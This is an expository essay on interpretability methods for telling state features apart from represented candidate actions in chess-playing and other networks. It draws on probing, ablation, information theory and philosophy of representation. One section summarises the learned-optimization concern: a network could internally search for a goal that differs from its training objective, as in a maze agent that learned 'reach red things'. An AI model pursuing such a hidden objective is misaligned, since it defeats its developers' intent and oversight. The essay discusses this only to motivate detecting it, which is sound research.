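# Telling descriptions of the situation apart from represented candidate actions inside neural networks

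## Two readings of a feature that predicts a network's next move

A neural network is a long numerical calculation whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out which quantities inside the calculation track which facts, and how they lead to the output. Much of this work uses networks that play board games, because anyone can check the facts of a position and whether a move is legal. Researchers would like to know whether such a network compares several moves before it plays one, or goes straight from the position to the move. To find out, they have to distinguish internal signals that describe the position from signals that represent moves the network may still choose or reject.

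Suppose a researcher finds a signal inside a chess network that is active whenever the network goes on to move a knight to the square e5. This observation fits two readings. The signal may be a state feature, which represents a fact about the board, such as that a knight on e5 could attack two pieces at once (a fork). Later parts of the calculation would then turn facts like this into moves. Or the signal may be a represented candidate action, which stands for the option of moving a knight to e5 and which later steps can choose or reject.

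This case is invented, but real ones are similar. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict human chess moves, split part of its internal activity into 8,192 signals, and labelled the first twenty from each of two layers by hand. One label is roughly "a square to which the player's knight can move to give check". Another is a square to which the player can advance a pawn to attack an enemy bishop. Each label both describes the position and picks out a move. The labels come from looking at the boards on which a signal is strongest, which cannot show whether the signal represents a fact about the position or a candidate move.

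### Reading and editing a network's activations

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, provides examples of most of the vocabulary. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a Leela network called BT4, which plays at grandmaster level from a single run of the network, without a separate search program. BT4 processes the board's 64 squares through 15 layers, or rounds of calculation, each of which updates every square using information from the others. After each layer, every square has a list of 1,024 numbers, called activations. The list for e5 after the seventh layer, for instance, represents what the network has computed about e5 and everything relevant to it roughly halfway through.

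A feature is a direction, neuron or pattern in the activations that tracks some property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features. A neuron is one number in the activations, while a direction is a weighted combination of many. Researchers have mostly moved away from single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to score, from one to five, how consistently a unit responded to one kind of thing. Neurons in the chess network BT4 averaged 2.05, and features from one of the study's two methods of decomposing the network averaged 4.15. Some of those features are very simple. One in the first layer is active exactly where an enemy knight stands. One in the last layer marks the destination square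 of the network's top move, and is right 99.2% of the time when active.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. The knight signal is still ambiguous under this definition, because the concept could be the fork or the move. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that the field use philosophy's distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical thing that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. Two researchers can agree on the exact direction that is the vehicle and still disagree about its content. Even agreement on content may not settle whether the feature represents a candidate action, since a feature whose content is "knight to e5" could simply record that the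 move is legal.

At the end of the calculation the network gives each possible move a logit, a raw score that a standard formula then converts into a probability. Monroe and colleagues describe how this works in their chess networks, and BT4 has a similar final step. From the activations of each square the network computes one vector for the square as a starting point and another for the square as a destination. The logit of a move from square s to square t is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by a constant:

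z(s→t) = q(s) · k(t) / √d

Here q(s) is the starting vector, k(t) is the destination vector, and d is the number of entries in each. The probability of a move is exp(z) for that move divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the moves. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave that move a logit of 2.04 and a pawn capture on g7 a logit of 2.26. The corresponding probabilities were 28.8% and 35.8%, so the network ranked the wrong move above the checkmate.

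Every network with this kind of output scores every move, just as an image classifier scores every label. A ranked list of moves at the output is therefore no evidence that earlier layers compared options. If the network does represent candidate moves and compare them, it must do so in those earlier layers.

One standard tool for finding such features is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property out of the activations. For the knight example, a researcher would record the activations on e5 in thousands of positions, along with whether the network then played Ne5, and fit a logistic regression to predict the move from the activations. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to a particle-physics network, points out that a linear probe gives only a lower bound, because it misses information stored in a nonlinear form. A more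 common problem for the present question is that the probe would succeed on either reading, since a good description of a position also predicts the move.

In the position with the missed checkmate, Lin and colleagues ablated a first-layer feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, meaning they set it to zero to see what depended on it. The probability of the mating move rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect (91.7%), which is good evidence that the feature does register the pawn.

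Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Lin and colleagues did something similar within a single chess position. They took a feature that marks squares a black rook defends and copied its activation from g7, which the rook defended, to h7, which it did not. The probability of the queen's mating capture on h7 fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

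In both chess experiments, editing a feature changed the network's preference among moves, even though the feature described the position (a pawn's location in one, a rook's reach in the other). So a feature can have a large causal effect on a move without being a token for that move. Zeroing the knight signal should make Ne5 less likely whether the signal registers a fork or represents Ne5 itself as an option.

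### Why it matters whether the network holds candidates

Much of the interest in this distinction comes from AI safety, particularly from a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

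They worry that training might produce a network that is an optimizer in this sense but has a different objective from the one it was meant to learn. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would go competently to the wrong place. If a network does search, finding the objective it searches with might reveal such a mismatch before the agent is tried in a new maze. Reporting candidate actions inside a network therefore also gives people a reason to look for the scores and the objective that go with them.

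In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) start from the same definition and find it less clear than it looks. They draw a looser account from familiar examples, such as tree search in chess programs, and disputed ones, such as natural selection. Broadly, these processes generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the remaining set.

The core of both accounts is generate-and-evaluate search, in which a system produces a set C of several options, assigns a score V(a) to each option a, and outputs the option with the highest score. Look-ahead is a weaker notion that means using information about later moves to choose the present one, whether or not the network compares several lines of play.

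Monroe and colleagues turned one of their own networks into a clean example of generate-and-evaluate search. The network has two outputs, the logits of moves and a prediction of who will win. In one set-up, it played the move with the highest logit. In the other, a small program tried each legal move, ran the network on the resulting position, and played the move with the best predicted result. The second set-up certainly searches, and in a typical position it needs about twenty times the computation because it runs the network once for each legal move. It was only modestly stronger, with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 2466 against 2374, and 97.2% of test puzzles solved against 93.5%. Good play alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a search took place. It remains uncertain whether anything like the second procedure happens inside the network during a single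 run in the first set-up.

How such networks are trained doesn't settle this either. Leela's networks learn to predict the moves that a tree search ended up preferring, which rewards them for reproducing the results of search, whether or not they search themselves. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, expected that they would not. He argued that training fixes the amount of computation a network may use, and search uses computation that could run better rules of thumb. NicholasKees and janus add that a transformer (the type of network BT4 is) cannot send information back to an earlier layer, so a step that scores candidates would have to be learned again in every layer that uses it. These arguments support a low prior on internal search, but they don't rule out a shallow search that handles several moves in parallel.

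Generate-and-evaluate search needs members of C somewhere inside the network, so misreading a feature as one of them can lead to a false finding of search. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which BT4 gives Ne5 a probability of 42.7%. Ne5 is a sacrifice and the only move that keeps White's advantage, though strong human players may prefer the natural bishop move to g2. The features that contributed to Ne5 seem to concern an open file for a rook, a later queen check on f7, and the bishop's development to g2. Lin and colleagues speak of the network "evaluating" the sacrifice, which may be right. But the same features also fit a simpler explanation, in which information about the position and what could follow from it adds to the logit of Ne5, and the network never compares that move with another. Someone who treated every feature involving a move as a candidate would count several options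 here and report a search that may not have happened.

The opposite mistake is to equate search with "babble and prune", which means producing whole solutions and discarding the bad ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), objected in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that many people do this, when capable searchers mostly work through constraints and smaller problems instead. For example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is tight and that shops are plentiful, so they find a free hour first, preferably just before going home because of the frozen food, and then take whichever shop is nearby. Each constraint rules out many plans that the person never thought of individually. Even A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, does not compare complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle.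 It solves smaller problems, such as reaching Sacramento, and uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide which ones to pursue. Wentworth defines general-purpose search, without reference to candidates, as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well on it.

Vendrov thought this use of "search" was too broad because it would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a textbook method that solves a set of equations directly without considering alternatives. He wanted to reserve the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects how to interpret experiments. If Wentworth is right about how capable systems search, a researcher who looks for rival options inside a network and finds none has evidence against generate-and-evaluate search, but much weaker evidence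 against search in general.

How much the objection matters for chess depends on what the network would search over. Wentworth conceded in a comment that babbling is fine when a problem is small, and choosing among twenty or so legal moves is a small problem, unlike choosing a plan ten moves deep. So if a network searches at all, explicit candidates are more plausible for the next move than for whole lines of play. NicholasKees and janus raise a possibility that would make the distinction between descriptions and candidates harder to draw. A chess player can search over threats instead of moves, since any successful plan has to deal with a serious threat, and a network might do the same. A feature that means "a fork is available on e5" would then both describe the board and be one of the items in the search, even though no feature represented the move Ne5.

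## Why a description of the situation can predict the action

Let x be the input, such as a chess position, and let s(x) be a property that depends only on the position and the rules, not on the move the network chooses. An internal quantity f(x) is a state feature for s if its value tracks s(x) across positions, and if later parts of the network use it as information that s holds. The g2 pawn feature that Lin and colleagues ablated in BT4 fits this definition well.

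The requirement about use is the main way to tell a represented candidate action from a description of the situation. The position and the rules of chess determine even whether Ne5 is the best move, so a feature that represents this is still a state feature if later steps use it as one more fact about the position.

Threats are the simplest kind. A threat feature might represent that the opponent could give checkmate next move. This threat makes moving the king, blocking the line, capturing the attacker or giving check first more likely, and most other moves less likely, but it doesn't specify which of these replies the player will choose.

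Legality is closer to action, because each fact about legality concerns exactly one move. If a network plays only legal moves and chooses evenly among twenty of them, each legal move has a 5% chance of being played, while an illegal move has none. If only one move is legal, legality determines the choice. Othello-GPT is a difficult case because it has features that represent legality.

A representation of closeness to a goal can be even harder to tell apart from a candidate action. Some channels in a maze-solving network mark where the goal is, and a feature that is active when the goal is one square to the left will predict a step left almost perfectly. A network might also compute the distance to the goal from each of the four neighbouring squares. Those four numbers describe the maze, but if the network then steps to the square with the lowest number, they also look a lot like scores for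 four candidate actions.

### A threat that predicts the defence

Suppose a threat is present in half of all positions. The network defends in 90% of the threatened positions and in 10% of the others, where a defensive move happens to be good for some other reason. In 1,000 positions the counts are:

| | Network defends | Network does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 450 | 50 |
| No threat | 50 | 450 |

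Suppose also that one feature inside the network is 1 when there is a threat and 0 when there isn't. A probe that uses only this feature and predicts "defend" whenever it is 1 will be right in 900 of the 1,000 positions, while a guess would be right in about 500.

Mutual information measures the same relationship in bits. It is the uncertainty about the choice D before seeing the threat T, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

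I(D;T) = H(D) − H(D|T)

The network defends in exactly half the positions, so H(D) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a threat makes one choice 90% likely and leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The threat feature therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the choice. Nothing in this network represents defending, but the threat feature could add to the logit of every move that would stop the checkmate.

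A network that does represent defending as an option could produce the same table. For example, it could represent the option in half of all positions, choose it in 90% of those, and play a defensive move in 10% of the remaining positions through some other mechanism. The probe would again score 90% and the feature would carry the same 0.53 bits.

A feature that represents a candidate action can predict the choice less accurately than the threat feature does. If the network represents defending as a candidate in every position but defends in only half of them, the feature for defending is always active and carries no information about the choice. So higher predictive accuracy doesn't reliably make it more likely that a feature represents a candidate.

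### Why measures of information cannot separate them

The problem goes beyond this example. In a network without randomness, an activation z = f(x) and the chosen action a = g(x) are both functions of the input x. Any statistical relationship between them comes from how both vary across the positions in the dataset.

If the policy (the rule the network uses to choose a move in each position) depends on a state feature, the feature will usually carry some information about the action. An exception is a network that defends when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, where each holds half the time. Knowing only one of the conditions leaves the probability of defending at 50%, although the choice depends on both. Such exact cancellations should be rare in practice, so we should expect a useful description to correlate somewhat with the action.

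Now fix the whole input. There is one possible value of z and one possible action, so no uncertainty remains for z to reduce:

I(Z;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z) = 0 − 0 = 0

If a program instead draws its move at random from the network's probabilities, H(A|X) is no longer zero. But the input already determines those probabilities, and the randomness of the draw is independent of the activations, so knowing z still doesn't help predict the move once the input is known. The same holds whether a probe reads a threat, a candidate move or a later move out of Leela.

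Looking at a whole layer rather than one feature doesn't help either. Later layers compute the action from all the activations at an earlier layer, so together those activations must contain everything needed to determine the action. In the threat example, every layer as a whole carries the full 1 bit about whether the network will defend, even the first layer, where hardly any computation has happened. A powerful enough probe, such as the rest of the network, could predict the action perfectly from the first layer.

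Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a closely related argument about the language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT computes its internal representations from a sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different representations, which they argue is a mild assumption, the representations contain exactly as much. They concluded that the usual form of probing might not be well founded, and that researchers needed a formal account of how easy a property is to extract.

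Ease of extraction is worth measuring, but it helps little in telling a description of the situation apart from a candidate action. An encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original but is much less useful to someone without the key. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) develops a measure that can increase when processing makes a property easier to learn. However, a threat feature that occupies a single neuron is as easy to read as any represented candidate action, and a probe can predict the defence from it just as easily.

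Whether a feature represents a threat or an option depends on how later steps of the computation use it, so an experimenter has to examine those steps.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to read chess knowledge out of a network, shows that a probe can find a lot without answering this question. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and the paper examines the network without the search.

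They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and passed pawns. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, at many stages of the network's training. A penalty pushed each probe to use few of the 16,384 activations in a layer. They then tested the probes on 30,000 new positions.

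Probes could read many concepts from the network. In the longer first version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from ten layers in and after 64,000 training steps (an r² of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Probes also did well on whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Accuracy was generally low on the raw input or a network with random weights, and zero when the labels were random. This is good evidence that training had made these facts easier to read.

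One of the concepts, much like the threat in the example, was whether the opponent could give checkmate in a single move if it were their turn. The probe's accuracy kept rising through the layers. In 2021 McGrath and colleagues took this to suggest that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. In 2022 they said more cautiously that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded". Working out a mate threat does require information about what the opponent could do, but the result is a fact about the position, and the move it involves isn't one the network can choose. That fact could be part of look-ahead without any feature representing a candidate move.

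Other results are harder to classify. In the 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues also decomposed the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels. One pattern in the third layer seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark possible moves for the current player, more strongly where the move was better, such as the capture of an undefended queen on d2. This second pattern may be a set of scored options, but a map of squares where there is something worth capturing would look the same. McGrath and colleagues said that nobody should treat such interpretations as definitive before validating them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

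The AlphaZero study also used two labels that separated possible actions from actual ones. One recorded whether a player could capture on a given square, and the other whether a capture happened there on the next move of the recorded game. This contrast is useful, but human players made the recorded moves. A probe that predicted them would show that the position made the capture attractive, but would be little evidence of whether AlphaZero had represented the capture as its own option.

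Later studies extended this work to other networks and concepts. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that a network trained only on written sequences of chess moves represents the board and uses it in its computations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed an 18-layer transformer for human concepts, using the activations for the move the model chose. Using those activations makes the ambiguity worse, since a probe for a fork could succeed by reading either the board or the chosen move that creates the fork.

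Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came closer to comparing actions. They distinguished static concepts, which appear in one position, from dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions and motivate a plan. To find a dynamic concept, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, that satisfied

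v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t, where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations along the better and worse lines. After filtering the results for usefulness and novelty, they showed example positions to four grandmasters. All four then agreed with AlphaZero's moves more often on new puzzles, one of them going from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12.

These directions evidently capture something useful about good plans, although the sample was very small. But the tree search supplied the alternative lines, feeding the network each position along them one board at a time. The experiment compares the network's descriptions of those boards, so it doesn't show whether the network represents both lines when given only the starting position.

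### What controls on a probe can rule out

Another concern is that a probe, as a trained model itself, may succeed by learning the task from its own training data rather than by finding something in the network's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by probing a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorizing the one assigned to each word.

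Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe could memorize most of the random labels, so its slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence about ELMo.

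Control tasks have limits even for this purpose. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that they suit properties of individual words, but how to apply them elsewhere is less clear. Chess positions seldom repeat, so a researcher would have to attach the random labels to something that does, such as an arrangement of pawns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which a probing method ranked last on selectivity although other tests had favoured it. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain what the control task needs.

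Even a perfect control task would not show whether the probe in the threat example detects the threat or a represented action of defending. The network contains a threat feature that predicts defending, so a simple probe could use that feature without memorizing labels and would have high selectivity.

A more targeted control holds the suspected explanation fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they detected more than position.

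The same approach works for the threat. The control shuffles the labels "defend" and "something else" among only the 500 threatened positions, in 450 of which the network defends. A pure threat feature has the same value in all 500, so a probe using it can do no better than predict "defend" every time. This gives 90% accuracy with both the real and the shuffled labels. Selectivity is therefore zero, which shows that the probe detected only the threat. *Conditional probing* (2021) generalizes this idea by measuring how much usable information a representation adds to a chosen baseline.

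If a different feature passes this control, it carries information about the choice beyond the presence of a threat. That information could still be another fact about the position, such as whether the player has a stronger counterattack. In the example, the threat accounts for 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice. The rest of the position must account for the other 0.47 bits, whether or not the network represents any options.

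None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with that task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one model's representations with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. A network may therefore not use a property that a probe can read, in which case the property is neither a state feature nor a candidate action. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to treat several possible moves decoded from a network as rival options.

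Comparing matched chess positions is more informative. Some comparisons use positions where the network makes the same move for different reasons, such as Ne5 as a fork, a block or a retreat. A signal that is active only for the fork probably describes the fork. If it is active in all three cases, the fork doesn't explain it, but the signal might still represent a broader fact, such as e5 being a good square for a knight. Other comparisons use positions that contain the same threat but lead to different moves. A signal that differs between these positions must carry information about something besides the threat.

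Such matching can never be complete. If a network without randomness makes different moves in two positions, the positions must differ somewhere, and a researcher can always offer that difference as a descriptive explanation. Some facts also can't be varied one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so a researcher can't change one fact without changing the other.

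Matched comparisons can also mistake a candidate action for a description of the situation. Suppose the network represents defending as a candidate action whenever there is a threat, but counterattacks in 50 of the 500 threatened positions. The feature for defending would be active in all 500 positions, just like the threat feature. Since it wouldn't distinguish the positions where the network defends from those where it doesn't, a researcher relying on the matched comparison would label it a threat feature.

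## What makes an activation stand for an option under consideration

Prediction can't reliably pick out candidate actions, so a definition has to start from how the rest of the system uses them. This is easiest to see in a hand-coded program, because anyone can read the code and check what each part does.

A very simple chess engine first lists the legal moves in the current position. It then tries them one at a time on a copy of the board and scores each resulting position, perhaps by adding up the values of each side's pieces. Finally, it plays the move with the best score. The listed moves are the engine's candidates. Ne5 can be on the list without being played, but if someone deleted it from the list, the engine would never play it, however good it was.

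Now take a website where two people play each other. Its program could build the list with the same code, but it uses the list only to reject any move a player enters that isn't on it. This list describes what the rules allow, and the program never scores the moves or chooses among them. The two lists could be identical in content and format, so only the way each is used shows which one holds candidates.

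How the list is used also determines what counts as a mistake. Many engines initially list some illegal moves, such as ones that would leave their own king in check, and discard them later. Engines may also skip moves that look hopeless. Doing either doesn't necessarily make an engine play worse. On the website, though, listing an illegal move would let a player break the rules, and omitting a legal move would prevent a player from making it.

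### The definition

An internal state r is a represented candidate action for an action a if it meets three conditions:

1. r specifies a, so that later steps can distinguish a from other actions.
2. r can be active without the network taking a.
3. Later computation inside the network can accept or reject a by operating on r, for example by comparing its score with a rival's.

The third condition matters most for telling candidate actions apart from descriptions of the situation. A feature that records whether Ne5 is legal meets the first two conditions, since it concerns one particular move and is active whether or not the network plays it.

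The definition doesn't require a network to represent several candidates at once, or to score them. A network could consider one option at a time and accept the first that passes some check. Whether a real network represents competing options and whether it scores them are separate questions for experiments.

A settled plan also specifies an action, but the network has already accepted it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, suggests that human intentions both direct what people do and describe their future, so that they can plan around it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a bodily example. When the brain issues a command to raise an arm, other motor systems tense muscles in the legs and pelvis before any feedback arrives, because the command is a reliable sign that the arm will soon be up. Bracing this way for every movement under consideration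 would make little sense. So if other parts of a network already treat Ne5 as the coming move, the state that represents it is probably a plan. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a later layer might still override the plan.

Output probabilities don't count either. A program may use them to choose among moves, but only after the network has finished running.

An affordance is an opportunity for action that a situation offers, such as a gap someone could walk through or an object someone could grasp. The term comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson, though Millikan notes that he did not advocate speculating about inner representations. A legal move is an affordance of a chess position. It exists whether or not anything represents it, and a network could represent it purely as a fact about the position, as the website's program does.

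### Whether an option describes, directs or does neither

Philosophers commonly distinguish representations of facts from representations of what to do by their direction of fit. Millikan illustrates this with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which may be an inventory of what someone has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* applies the same distinction to beliefs, which are true or false, and desires, which are satisfied or unsatisfied.

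The website's list of legal moves is like the inventory, and the engine's final command to play a move is like the shopping list. The engine's entry for Ne5 differs from both because its purpose is to give the engine a move to score. It serves that purpose even if the engine then rejects Ne5. In that case the entry wasn't false, because it never recorded that the engine would play the move, and the engine didn't disobey an instruction.

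Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, argues that people have a third basic attitude of this neutral kind. Someone can entertain Spinoza's claim that the order of ideas is the same as the order of things without believing it or wanting it to be true. Kriegel also distinguishes considering a proposition, which aims at something like working out whether to believe it, from contemplating it with no such aim, as when someone imagines world peace because the thought is soothing. An option under consideration is closer to a proposition being considered, so a neutral attitude can still play a role in a decision.

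The analogy is limited because Kriegel's case rests largely on what entertaining a thought feels like, which doesn't help explain a chess engine, and because Kriegel is concerned with deciding what to believe rather than what to do. Kriegel also leaves open whether considering is a distinct attitude or just entertaining with a desire to know the answer. The corresponding question about the engine is easy to answer, because the entry is the same data in both programs and only the surrounding loop makes it an option.

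### Representations that describe and direct at once

Millikan would classify options differently. She argues that a representation of a possible action is directive, because there is no reason to represent what one can do unless this sometimes leads to doing it. A directive representation has the function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about what it represents. A thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its type keep being reproduced. A directive representation need not succeed often, so desires are directive on this account even if most go unfulfilled.

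Millikan also holds that one representation can describe and direct at the same time. She calls these representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her example is a hen's food call, which means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. The call leads directly to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about the food and combining it with a desire to eat. She thinks perceived affordances work similarly, with the perception of a room's layout both describing the room and guiding movement through it.

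Her argument that possible actions are always directive seems too strong. Someone walking near a cliff has good reason to represent the possibility of stepping over the edge, namely to avoid it. The website represents possible moves in order to reject everything else. Even where representing an option sometimes leads to the action, it works differently from the hen's call, because a comparison with other options can stop the action.

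The pushmi-pullyu idea fits a different kind of feature much better. Suppose a feature registers that a knight on e5 would fork two pieces, and its only effect is to raise the logit of Ne5. The feature both describes the fork and pushes the network towards that move, with no intermediate step at which the move could be rejected.

The pushmi-pullyu category may also be too broad. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's, which base content on function, imply that every representation is pushmi-pullyu if simple ones are. If so, the category couldn't separate descriptions of legal moves from any other representation. Shea replies that his own theory avoids this result. A descriptive state may contribute to many behaviours, but "do one of these many things" is rarely a useful explanation of how a system succeeds, so the state doesn't acquire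 that instruction as a second content.

Some evidence from neuroscience supports a version of Millikan's view. She cites Marc Jeannerod's work suggesting that imagining a movement and performing it partly involve the same area of the brain. He also suggests, she notes, that we imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways. A candidate would then be a command that is inhibited. A network could work like this, with each option leading to action unless something suppresses it, or it could hold options that have no effect until a later step selects one. Both designs satisfy the definition above.

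### Descriptive and directive content in Shea's account

Shea bases content on what explains a system's success at its task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilized. In simplified form, a state R that carries information about a condition C has

- the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C helps to explain the success directly;
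- the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's being the case when R is active helps to explain the success directly, for some reason other than R's producing C.

The feature for White's g2 pawn in the chess network BT4 is presumably descriptive on this account, since it helps the network only if there is a pawn on g2. The command to play a move, by contrast, is directive.

Shea applies the account to a model by Rafal Bogacz of how the brain chooses between actions. The model holds a probability for each available action, representing how likely it is that the action will bring a reward. When new sensory input S arrives, it updates the probability of each action Aᵢ by Bayes' rule:

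P(Aᵢ | S) = P(S | Aᵢ) P(Aᵢ) / Σⱼ P(S | Aⱼ) P(Aⱼ)

If a result exceeds a threshold, the model performs the corresponding action. Otherwise, the results become the starting probabilities for the next round of input.

Rival options clearly compete for selection in this model. Yet Shea gives directive content only to the model's outputs and treats the probabilities as descriptive, because they help by being accurate about which action will pay off. A state carrying the number 0.7 describes an action's prospects, but it is also a candidate, because crossing the threshold leads to the action. So showing that a feature is descriptive in Shea's sense doesn't rule out that it is also a candidate.

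Another of Shea's cases is closer to an unscored entry in the engine's list. Rats have place cells, neurons that are each active when the rat is in a particular location. When a rat plans a route, these cells also run through sequences of locations where the rat isn't, until a sequence reaches somewhere with a reward, and the rat takes the shortest such route. A place cell active during planning doesn't represent where the rat is, and it isn't yet an instruction to go anywhere. Shea suggests that its content may be suppositional, something like "suppose you were at x", or incomplete, like a name that isn't yet part of a sentence, but he doesn't decide between them.

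"Suppose I played Ne5" is probably the best paraphrase of an entry in the engine's list. But Shea doesn't define suppositional content as he does the other two kinds of content, so the label doesn't provide a test.

Other philosophers would classify the entry as descriptive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, discusses a tradition going back to David Lewis in which a signal is a command if its receiver always responds in the same way, and a statement if the receiver deliberates about how to respond. An option that a network deliberates over would then be a statement. Ward herself argues that a directive state is a representation, and not just a trigger like the heartbeat that pushes blood around the body, only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in the brain's premotor cortex can produce a grasp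 with different fingers or from different starting positions. By this standard, a state that can only cause the output Ne5 is a trigger, whereas a goal such as winning the queen might qualify as a directive representation.

These accounts conflict partly because "directive" means different things in them. The neutral reading fits the engine best, since an entry can serve its purpose when the engine rejects the move, and can specify an illegal move without harm. Researchers can still test whether later steps accept or reject an option without settling the philosophical classification.

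### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* comes closer to an experimental procedure. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher needs to know what it means for the model to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria. She presents them as building blocks of a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

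The first is information. The activations must carry information about the property, which researchers can establish by training a successful probe. The second is use. An experimenter changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leaves everything else as unchanged as possible, and checks whether the system does its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the property, so Harding requires the change to make every successful probe less certain, provided the probe is a plausible stand-in for those layers. If h is the activation, a(h) the altered activation and g such a probe, the requirement is

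H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H again measures uncertainty. The third criterion is misrepresentation. It must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong, so that later steps treat "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun.

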